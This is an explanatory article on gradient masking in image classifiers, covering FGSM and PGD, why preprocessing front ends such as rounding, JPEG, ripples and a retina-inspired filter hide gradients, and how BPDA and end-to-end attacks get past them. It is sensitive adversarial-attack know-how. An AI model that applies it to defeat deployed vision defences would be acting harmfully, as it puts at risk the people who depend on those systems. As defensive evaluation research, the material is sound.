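# Gradient masking by nonlinear input preprocessing, and how FGSM and PGD attacks get past it

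## Image classifiers, front ends, and how FGSM and PGD work

Gradient masking occurs when a neural network's gradients are of little use for finding inputs that fool the network, even though such inputs exist. The term comes from research on adversarial images, which are pictures altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gets them wrong. Masking is a particular concern with defences that pass every picture through a processing step, called a front end, before it reaches the classifier. Two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), often fail against these defences. This may be because the classifier has become harder to fool, or only because the front end has made the gradients the attacks follow unreliable.

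### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. Below, "pixel" means one of these numbers. The classifier is a function h that turns the list into one score per class, usually a probability, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, written θ, which are learned during training.

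Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the classifier's prediction is for an image x with correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, adjusting them to lower the loss while the image stays fixed. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, to change the pixels so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network, and for an attack it continues back to the pixels.

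### The radius, and the two attacks

An adversarial image must stay close to the original, because otherwise an attacker could change the classifier's answer just by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The limit here is the radius ε, the most the attacker may change any pixel, and all the pixels may change at once. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or about 0.031, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the standard budget. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels per colour, so this allows a shift of up to eight levels.

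Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. The two can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for reference, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at radius 8/255. RobustBench measured that robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a widely used package that runs several gradient attacks and one query-based attack with fixed settings. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against all attacks at the same radius, because another attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed.

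Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the attacked image, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the radius could raise it more.

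Deep networks are not straight-line functions, and the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the slope a little way off. PGD takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to between 0 and 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a version that starts at a random point within the radius. An attacker can restart it from many such points and keep the best result. The paper's hardest CIFAR-10 test used 20 steps of 2/255. Four steps are enough to move a pixel by the full ε, and the remaining sixteen correct the direction.

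A two-pixel classifier is simple enough to run both attacks by hand. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values. A positive score means "cat", a negative one means "dog", and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The original image is a cat with pixels (0.50, 0.30), which gives a score of 0.20, a 55% probability of "cat" and a loss of 0.60. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (−0.90, +0.45). Its signs are (−1, +1), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second increases the loss. Both attacks use a radius of 0.10. PGD uses a step size of 0.04 and, to keep the sums simple, starts from the original image.

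| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | cat |
| FGSM | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | dog |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.08 | cat |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.04 | dog |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | dog |

The third PGD step would have reached (0.38, 0.42), but the projection moved it back to (0.40, 0.40). Both attacks end at the same point because the classifier is linear and the gradient's signs never change.

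At a radius of 8/255 this attack would have failed. The score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.031 × 3, or about 0.09, which is too little to change the label from cat. Real images are more vulnerable because they have so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the possible shift in a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays the same. If the average absolute weight is m, a radius of 8/255 can shift the score by 0.06m with two pixels and by 96m with 3,072. Their linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at a radius of 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

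Both attacks use only the sign of the gradient, not its size. If the gradient in the example had been a million times smaller, the attacked images would have been identical. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, count this as an advantage because the attack makes rapid progress even where gradients are small. But the signs have to be right. If the gradient had had the wrong sign for the second pixel, FGSM would have produced (0.40, 0.20), with a score of 0.10, and the classifier would still have labeled the picture a cat. If the gradient had been exactly zero, FGSM would not have changed the image.

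On an ordinary network, the gradient is reliable enough that PGD became known as close to the best possible gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so surviving PGD came to count as serious evidence for a defence. But those experiments used networks without a front end.

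### Front ends

A front end is a processing step g that changes the image x before the classifier receives it. The classifier h is called the backbone, and the defended model is h(g(x)). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) write their defences this way in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. The output of g is usually an image that looks much like the input, and the defender hopes that g has removed the attacker's changes.

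Rounding is the simplest kind. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduces the number of brightness levels a pixel can take, and Guo and colleagues go down to three bits, or eight levels. Those levels are about 0.14 apart, so rounding removes most changes of 0.031. But roughly one in five moves a pixel to the next level, which makes the change more than four times as large.

JPEG compression discards fine detail. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that it often undid much of the damage from small FGSM changes but could not undo the damage from larger ones.

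Denoising networks learn from examples how to clean images. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes one trained to make the classifier's top-level outputs match those for the unattacked picture, whereas an ordinary denoiser is trained to match the pixels.

Other filters are modelled on the eye. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), Yue, Zhang and colleagues simulate a grid of light-sensitive cells in which current flows between neighbours and smooths the image.

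Front ends appeal to defenders because they don't require redesigning the backbone. Xu and colleagues stress that their method leaves the model unchanged, needs little computation and combines with other defences. Some defenders do retrain the backbone on processed images, as Yue and colleagues do while keeping their filter fixed. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) instead freeze the backbone and train the front end. Guo and colleagues also say that g should ideally be complicated, random and impossible to differentiate, so that an attacker struggles even with full knowledge of both g and h.

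The standard comparison is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial images generated against it as it learns. In Mądry and colleagues' version, PGD searches for the change to each training image that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, has an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. A front end that gave an ordinary backbone 80 or 90% accuracy under attack at the same radius would therefore be remarkable, and a flaw in the attack would be the first thing to suspect.

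### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy means little without a statement of what the attacker had access to. A white-box attacker knows the whole defended model, including the front end and all weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes one exception, for random values that the defence draws at test time. The attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

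A query-only attacker cannot see inside the model or get gradients from it. The attacker submits images, sees either the full class probabilities or only the top class, and searches for an adversarial image by trial and error.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on one model and tries them on another. Many of them fool the second model too, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker needs no access to the target, although a few queries help a good deal. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model on labels collected by querying a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. After 800 queries, FGSM images made on the substitute at the large radius of 0.3 fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time.

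These categories do not quite cover an attacker who has the backbone and its weights but does not know that a front end exists. Guo and colleagues call this attacker gray-box and tested their defences against it. Such an attacker computes the gradient on h alone, which is a front-end-blind attack, while an end-to-end attack computes it through h and g together. One of their front ends averages predictions over 30 random crops of the image. Under front-end-blind attack on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it kept accuracy at 40 to 60%. The undefended network had failed in nearly all cases, and the highest accuracy anyone could expect was 76%. This result applies to an attacker who does not know about the front end. It does not give the defence's white-box robust accuracy, even though the attacker had every weight of the backbone.

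### Masking is not robustness

The term gradient masking comes from Papernot and colleagues, who applied it to defences that build a model without "useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar one in a stored collection and so has no gradient to follow. A front end can have the same effect by making the gradient zero, random or misleading. Athalye and colleagues describe two ways for a white-box attacker to get around this. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) substitutes the derivative of a simpler function, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws.

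Robustness means that few or no adversarial images exist within the radius. Masking stops the usual method from finding these images but doesn't remove them. Kurakin and colleagues describe the difference using decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the predicted class changes. A robust model has boundaries further from the images, while masking makes the search for the boundaries fail without moving them much.

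Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images of radius 0.15 and attacked it with FGSM at radius 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.12% of images when it used the network's own gradient, and on 38.54% when it was computed on a substitute model and transferred. The network was still vulnerable to additional adversarial images that its own gradient did not lead to.

When they trained with a radius of 0.3, the two figures fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, and they concluded that training against larger changes gives real protection from the transfer attack. That may be true of the one-step attack they ran, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM images at large radii overfit to those images and had no robustness against PGD.

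## What the chain rule shows about hidden and usable gradients

A preprocessing front end can both make a model harder to fool and hide the model's gradient. When the front end is simple enough to write as a formula, we can use the chain rule to separate the two effects.

### The gradient through a front end

Let u = g(x) be the processed image that reaches the backbone. Changing one input pixel may change several pixels of u, and each of those changes the loss. The chain rule adds up the contributions:

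∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ) · vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel j of the processed image, so the list v is the backbone's own gradient at g(x). The slopes ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ form a square table, the Jacobian J of the front end, with a row for each output pixel and a column for each input pixel. The sum for input pixel i runs down column i. In matrix notation this means swapping the rows and columns of J, which gives the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ, and the whole gradient is

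∇ₓL = Jᵀv

For a CIFAR-10 image, the table has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it has about 22.7 billion. An attacker never has to build it, because backpropagation computes the product Jᵀv directly. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a defence made of several filters, splits the gradient into the same factors and also uses these products to avoid building the table.

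An end-to-end attack follows Jᵀv. A front-end-blind attack leaves out Jᵀ and takes the backbone's gradient at x instead of at g(x). If the loss is roughly linear within the radius, three quantities describe what happens:

- Without the front end, the best attack raises the loss by ε · Σ|vᵢ|.
- With the front end, the best attack raises it by ε · Σ|(Jᵀv)ᵢ|.
- With the front end, the front-end-blind attack raises it by ε · Σ sign(vᵢ)(Jᵀv)ᵢ.

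Any drop from the first quantity to the second is real protection, but any further drop to the third disappears once the attacker uses the right gradient.

The five worked cases below use illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. They ignore the clipping of pixels to between 0 and 1. Unless stated otherwise, the backbone is linear, so v is the same everywhere.

### Averaging pixels

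Suppose g replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their mean, and the backbone has weights v = (3, −1). Raising either input pixel raises both outputs by half as much, so every entry of J is ½. Each entry of Jᵀv is then 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, so Jᵀv = (1, 1).

On the undefended model, the best step is (+ε, −ε), which raises the loss by 3ε + ε = 4ε. With the front end in place, the same step leaves the mean unchanged, so the front-end-blind attack gains 0. The end-to-end step (+ε, +ε) raises the mean by ε and the loss by 3ε − ε = 2ε. The front end therefore gives real protection, halving the damage from 4ε to 2ε. A tester who ran only the blind attack would believe that the front end had removed all the damage, because masking hides the remaining 2ε.

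The weights (3, −1) are the sum of (1, 1), which responds to the brightness of the pair, and (2, −2), which responds to the difference between the two pixels. Averaging erases that difference, so the (2, −2) part has no effect on the defended model. But it makes the second weight negative, and the blind attack wrongly uses that sign. Retraining the backbone on averaged images may not remove the (2, −2) part, because those images contain no difference between the pixels for training to act on.

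Protection depends as much on the backbone as on the front end. In the table, the averaging stays the same and only the weights change, with a block of three pixels in the last row.

| Backbone weights | Undefended | End-to-end | Front-end-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 4ε | 2ε | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 4ε | 4ε | 4ε |
| (2, −2) | 4ε | 0 | 0 |
| (5, −1, −1) | 7ε | 3ε | −ε |

Averaging gives no protection with weights (3, 1), and the blind attack works as well as the end-to-end one. With (2, −2), averaging protects completely without hiding any gradient. In the last row, the blind attack lowers the loss, making the classifier more confident of the right answer.

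### Reshaping each pixel smoothly

Some front ends apply one smooth, increasing function φ to each pixel separately, as gamma correction does to brighten the dark parts of a photograph. Output pixel i then depends only on input pixel i, so J is zero off its diagonal, and the gradient for pixel i is φ′(xᵢ) · vᵢ. If φ′ is positive everywhere, this gradient has the same sign as the backbone's own gradient vᵢ. FGSM and PGD use only signs, so the front end doesn't hide any information they need. Where φ is nearly flat, the front end shrinks the attacker's change, which gives real protection, but a backbone with larger weights would undo it.

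The exception arises when a computer rounds φ′ to exactly zero. One example is φ(x) = tanh(400(x − 0.5)), which turns the image almost into black and white, with values near −1 below a brightness of 0.5 and near +1 above it. The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), which software commonly computes from the stored value of tanh(z). Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For large z, tanh(z) is about 2e⁻²ᶻ below 1. Once this gap is less than half the spacing, the computer stores tanh(z) as exactly 1 and computes the derivative as 0. This happens when z exceeds 13 · ln 2, or about 9.01. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 4.5 for 16-bit numbers and 19.1 for 64-bit numbers.

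A pixel at 0.53 has z = 12, so its computed gradient is zero and FGSM does not change it. Yet lowering it by 8/255 would take it to 0.4986, just past the threshold, and the front end's output would fall from 1 to −0.50. The true derivative of tanh at z = 12 is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which a 32-bit floating-point number can represent, but the computer loses it when subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The equivalent formula 4/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)² avoids the subtraction and gives FGSM the correct sign. A pixel at 0.9 also has a computed gradient of zero, but that does not affect the test because no change within the radius would alter the output.

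This kind of rounding often happens at the other end of the model, in the loss. Defensive distillation, for example, is a training method that leaves networks extremely confident. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) attributed FGSM's failure against it to gradients so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to 0.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in networks with no defence. They trained classifiers to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, a network's raw scores for the two classes were 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, but the software returned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0,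 0), so every gradient further back was zero too. A similar-looking image with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 had a usable gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size to attack a ResNet-20 trained on clear and borderline marks. With cross-entropy as the loss, robust accuracy was 30.4% at radius 8/255 and 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker may change the image into any other. When they replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the raw scores, robust accuracy was 0% at every radius they tried. A second ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, also had zero gradients, but it kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 even with the corrected loss. A zero gradient therefore does not by itself show that adversarial images exist nearby.

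*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this error is at most the rounding error of the number format, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, divided by the main term of the gradient. That term shrinks as the classifier grows more confident. To reduce the error, the paper rescales the raw scores before computing the loss. An earlier version of this method divides them by the gap between the top two. For the ballot image above, this would reduce the gap from 97.8 to 1 and raise the wrong class's computed probability from 0 to 0.27, without changing which class scores highest.

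### Rounding to eight levels

Rounding each pixel to the nearest of eight levels, spaced Δ = 1/7 (about 0.143) apart, produces a step function. Its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. The end-to-end gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, regardless of the backbone. A more precise number format does not help, because the true gradient is zero at those points.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses a front end of this kind as a counterexample to CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at random points near an image. CLEVER would rate the defended model as highly robust no matter how sensitive its backbone was. Goodfellow also considered replacing the jumps with steep ramps to make the function continuous. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, the derivative is 5 on the ramps but still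 zero at the other four-fifths of points.

Those slopes average 1, which suggests a way around the problem. If the pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker raises all of them by ε, a fraction ε/Δ of them cross into the next level, and each of these jumps by Δ. The average movement is (ε/Δ) · Δ = ε, the same as without the front end. At a radius of 8/255, about 22% of pixels jump by 0.143 and 78% do not move, for an average of 0.031.

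Yang and Aamodt (2025) prove a version of this for a single value in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*. Suppose a pixel lies a fraction f of the way from one level to the next, and we add random noise spread evenly over a range one step wide. Rounding then gives the upper level with probability f and the lower one with probability 1 − f, so the average result is the pixel's original value. Averaged over the noise, rounding is therefore the identity function, whose slope is 1. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) proves the same for rounding down, with noise between zero and one step.

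This is why the identity is a good substitute for the derivative of rounding, and BPDA often uses it. The attacker applies the real rounding in the forward pass, takes the backbone's gradient at the rounded image, and passes that gradient back unchanged.

The average rise in loss is only useful to an attacker if individual images stay close to it, which depends on the number of pixels. With two pixels and unit weights, the loss should rise by 0.063 on average, but 61% of the time neither pixel reaches the next level and the loss doesn't change. With 3,072 pixels, the average rise is 96.4, and the standard deviation is only 3.3 if the pixels' positions between levels are independent. Rounding to eight levels therefore gives almost no protection for a linear backbone and an ordinary photograph. On a scanned page, by contrast, pixels at exactly 0 or 1 are 0.071 away from the nearest jump, so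 rounding completely removes a change of 0.031.

The substitute can also be wrong when the backbone is curved. Yang and Aamodt, who study rounding in the training of low-precision networks, give the example of f(u) = u³ − u/4, where u is a number rounded to the nearest integer. The function equals −0.75, 0 and 0.75 at u = −1, 0 and 1, so it rises with each jump. But its slope at u = 0 is −0.25, so the identity derivative gives a gradient with the wrong sign there. The slope at one level describes the backbone only near that level, but the attacker needs to know how the backbone's output changes between that level and the next. Coarser rounding puts the levels further apart, so the backbone can curve more between them.

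### A ripple too small to see

The rounding front end has no useful derivative. A front end can also have an exact, nonzero derivative at every point and still defeat the attack. Consider

g(x) = x + 0.002 · sin(2000x)

for each pixel. The output is never more than 0.002 from the input, about half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The derivative is 1 + 4 · cos(2000x), which swings between −3 and 5. It is negative wherever the cosine is below −¼. That is a fraction arccos(¼)/π of all positions, or about 42%, and for pixels there the exact gradient has the wrong sign.

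In this example, the backbone has unit weights, so the attacker wants every pixel as bright as possible. The radius is 8/255, which spans almost exactly ten ripples because the ripple repeats every 0.00314. FGSM brightens 58% of the pixels by the full radius and darkens the other 42% by the same amount, for a net gain of 16% of the radius, or about 0.005 per pixel.

PGD does worse. When it starts from the original image and takes steps of 0.0012, each pixel moves towards the nearest crest of the ripple, steps over it, and then steps back because the slope has reversed. The steps are too short to cross the falling part of the ripple, so no pixel reaches the next rise. After any even number of steps, about 76% of the pixels are back exactly where they started. The average gain alternates between about 0.0006 and 0.0010. Even if the steps were so small that every pixel settled on its crest,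 the average gain would be only about 0.002.

| Attack on the ripple | Average gain per pixel |
|---|---|
| FGSM, exact derivative | 0.005 |
| PGD, exact derivative, steps of 0.0012 | 0.001 or less |
| PGD, exact derivative, extremely small steps | 0.002 |
| FGSM, identity derivative | 0.031 |

An attacker who uses the identity derivative ignores the ripple, moves every pixel up and gains the full 0.031, as much as on the undefended model, so the ripple gives no real protection. An attacker could also recover the correct direction from the front end's outputs by comparing g at x + 0.01 and x − 0.01. The average slope over that distance is between 0.8 and 1.2 for every pixel, because the ripple is small by comparison.

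*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that gradients can be formally correct and still be of little use to an optimiser. One of its examples, a shallow bowl with a sine wave added, is close to this one. When the wave's frequency was high enough, a gradient estimate made only from values of the function was less noisy than one made from its exact derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that BPDA can help even on networks that are already differentiable, and the ripple is a simple case in which it would.

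### Why one step can beat many

An iterative attack has the same information as FGSM and more chances to use it, so it should do at least as well. When it does worse, Athalye and colleagues conclude that it has probably become stuck at a local optimum. This can happen with the ripple. PGD corrects its direction after every step, and if the slopes it measures come from features much smaller than the radius, every correction brings it back to the nearest crest. FGSM measures the slope once and then jumps over all ten ripples. Its direction is often wrong, but when it is right, the ripples along the way can't change it.

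*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives a more general account for a form of PGD that limits the total length of the change. How far the attack travels depends on both the length of its steps and how closely their directions align. When successive steps point in opposing directions, they cancel and the path resembles a random walk, and on the ripple they cancel almost completely.

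PGD also loops on models without masking, but in a different part of the permitted region. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained to be robust in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each step of fixed-step PGD depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever. They found that this was common on images where the attack failed, and that the loop often consisted of just two points. These loops lay on the boundary of the permitted region, where the projection kept pushing the image back. They saw none in the interior, although theory allows them. On the ripple, every pixel loops deep in the interior, never more than 0.0024 from where it began.

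FGSM can also beat PGD because PGD's steps are too small to reach the allowed radius. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked small undefended networks that detect phishing links and network intrusions. On the phishing data, accuracy averaged over radii from 0 to 0.30 was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD, so PGD was the weaker attack. But their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which can move an input by at most 0.10, a third of the distance FGSM covered in one step at the largest radius. Varying the step size confirmed that this setting caused the anomaly. The number of steps times the step size should be at least the radius before anyone treats such a result as a sign of masking.

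Masking can also stop FGSM but not PGD. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained on FGSM images can develop a loss that curves sharply close to each image. The gradient at the image is then misleading, but gradients slightly further away are reliable. FGSM fails because it uses only the gradient at the image, while PGD takes more steps and soon leaves the misleading region. A random first step can also move an attack out of this region. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that makes a small random change and then uses the rest of the allowed perturbation for one FGSM step. This attack was stronger than a two-step iterative attack against an adversarially trained ImageNet network. A random step should not work better than a gradient step, so the review interprets this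 result as a sign of masking.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats this kind of masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring the angle between the FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations. The wider the angle, the less well the gradient at the image predicts the loss further away.

### Many repeated steps

Some front ends apply an operation repeatedly, for example removing a little noise each time. If J₁ is the Jacobian of the first repetition and Jₙ that of the last, the Jacobian of the whole front end is the product Jₙ · · · J₂J₁, and products of many factors tend to become very small or very large. For a single pixel, twenty repetitions with a slope of 0.5 each give an overall slope of 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. With a slope of 1.5 each, they give about 3,325.

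FGSM and PGD still work as the gradient shrinks, until the computer rounds it to zero. Starting from a gradient of 1, that takes 25 halvings in 16-bit arithmetic and 150 in 32-bit. A small gradient does not necessarily mask anything, because the front end may really shrink the attacker's change. If its slope is one millionth, the change is a million times smaller when it reaches the backbone. But a front end that shrank every change this much would also erase the picture, so a usable one has to preserve or amplify changes in some directions.

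A growing gradient is the more misleading of the two. The output of an image filter stays between 0 and 1, so a slope of 3,325 cannot continue for more than 1/3,325 of the brightness range, or 0.0003, which is about a hundredth of the usual radius. Beyond that distance the output must flatten or reverse, so, much as with the ripple, the attacker has an exact slope that is valid only over a tiny distance.

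Metz and colleagues saw this in repeated computations outside image classification. In a simulated walking robot, the loss was smooth over a few simulation steps and became jagged as the number of steps grew. Averaging the loss over random runs made it look smooth again, but the spread of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

Memory is a further obstacle for large front ends, because backpropagation normally stores the results of every repetition. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives figures for diffusion models, image generators that can also clean a picture by removing noise in many small steps. A 2-gigabyte model needed up to 25 gigabytes to compute an exact gradient through five of those steps. The adjoint method keeps memory use constant but does not save time. According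 to the paper, an effective substitute derivative is also hard to find for such a cleaner, so using the identity will not always work for the attacker.

### What the formula leaves open

Each worked case used a single operation as the front end and a backbone simple enough to solve by hand. Real front ends combine several operations. JPEG compression, for instance, mixes the pixels within each small block and then rounds the result, so it may give some of the real protection of averaging while also hiding the gradient as rounding does. The size of each effect depends on the backbone, as the averaging table shows, and a trained backbone has millions of weights and is too nonlinear for a short formula to describe.

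Someone therefore has to run the attack, as *GateDrain* (2026) did for a system in which a small model on a device handles easy images and passes uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker aimed to overload the cloud by making every image go there. The study tested twelve preprocessing settings on 1,000 images, using 40-step PGD at radius 8/255. The preprocessing gave some protection when the attack ignored it. When PGD included the preprocessing in its gradient computation, at least 99.8% of attacked images went to the cloud in all twelve settings.

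So almost none of the protection was real, whereas averaging with weights (3, −1) did halve the damage. Nobody could have predicted that result from the filters' formulas. The same uncertainty applies to front ends even when every operation in them is known. Yue and colleagues' retina filter lets current flow between neighbouring cells, so it should behave at least partly like averaging, with some of its protection real and some only apparent. Boytsov and colleagues' trained denoiser is differentiable throughout, but its architecture alone does not determine whether its exact gradient is as trustworthy as gamma correction's or as misleading as the ripple's.

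## A retina-inspired filter attacked without and with its gradient

Yue and colleagues at Peking University attacked their retina filter without and then with its gradient. When the attack ignored the filter, the classifiers behind it kept 44 to 71% accuracy, and two of them reached 83 to 85% under PGD after a change to their training. When the attack used the filter's gradient, the protection disappeared, even though the filter processed images in the same way as before.

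### From pixel to filtered image

Gap junctions are electrical links that let current pass between neighbouring cells in the retina. Each light-sensitive cell produces its own random noise, but neighbouring cells usually receive similar light, so sharing current evens out the noise while keeping most of the picture. *A simple blind-denoising filter inspired by electrically coupled photoreceptors in the retina* (2018) uses this idea to clean up noisy photographs. Yue, Liu and colleagues began with a biologically detailed simulation of 100 cells and simplified it until it could process a whole image. The 2026 study puts the simplified version, called the G-filter, in front of an image classifier.

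The filter has one simulated cell per pixel. In the dark, a steady current of 40 picoamperes enters the cell, and light reduces it:

I(t) = 40 − 15.7 · x · f(t)

Here x is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, and f(t) is a pulse that rises from 0 to 1 and then fades. With the published time constants of 64 and 68 milliseconds, the pulse peaks after about 66 milliseconds. A bright pixel causes a large temporary drop in current, and a black pixel causes none.

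This current drives the cell's voltage Vᵢ:

C · dVᵢ/dt = −g_leak(Vᵢ − E) + Σⱼ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ(t)

C is the cell's capacitance, which determines how quickly a current changes the voltage. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage towards a resting level E of −70 millivolts. The second adds up the currents from up to four neighbouring cells. Each current is proportional to the difference in voltage between the two cells, so it pulls the cell's voltage towards its neighbour's. The conductance g_gap is the same for every link and is the filter's only adjustable setting.

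The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds. For each cell, the filter keeps the largest absolute voltage P that the cell reached, and then rescales these values across the image:

output = (P − min P) / (max P − min P)

The lowest peak becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result is a greyscale image of the original size, which goes to the backbone.

### How nonlinear the filter is

Yue and colleagues say that the filter's nonlinear operations hide the gradient. Their equations imply that most of the filter is linear, although they do not draw this inference themselves. Every term in the voltage equation is either a constant or proportional to a voltage or a pixel value. At any moment, each cell's voltage is therefore a constant minus a weighted sum of pixel values, and the voltages together form a blurred negative of the picture. Any nonlinearity must come from the later steps of taking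 absolute values, picking the peaks and rescaling.

Taking absolute values adds no nonlinearity. With the published constants, a cell's voltage is about −41 millivolts in the dark, and light moves it towards −70. The voltage never crosses zero, so the absolute value only reverses its sign.

Picking the peaks would also be linear if every cell peaked at the same moment. With the same constants, all cells would peak at about 92 milliseconds for an evenly lit image. For real images, Yue and colleagues found that 99.99% of peaks fell between 60 and 120 milliseconds. A voltage curve is nearly flat around its peak, so small timing differences have little effect. The derivative is also easy to obtain because it consists of the blur's weights at the moment each cell peaks. None of these weights is negative at the conductances used in the study, so brightening a pixel never lowers a cell's peak, and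 the sign reversals that made the ripple so misleading do not occur.

Rescaling is the most nonlinear operation. The darkest and brightest spots of the blurred picture set the scale for every output pixel, so changing one of those spots changes the whole image. Rescaling also stretches contrast. If the blurred picture covers only half the brightness range, rescaling doubles every difference in it, including those an attacker introduced.

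How much the blur removes depends on the pattern of the attacker's change. Yue and colleagues compared two gap-junction conductances, 5 and 0.5 nanosiemens. If an attacker brightens and darkens alternate pixels like the squares of a checkerboard, the blur leaves only about 3% of this pattern at 5 nanosiemens and about a quarter at 0.5, relative to an even change of the same size. If the attacker instead brightens one half of the picture and darkens the other, almost all of the change survives the blur, and rescaling may then enlarge it. The filter should therefore give some real protection against fine-grained changes and much less against broad ones.

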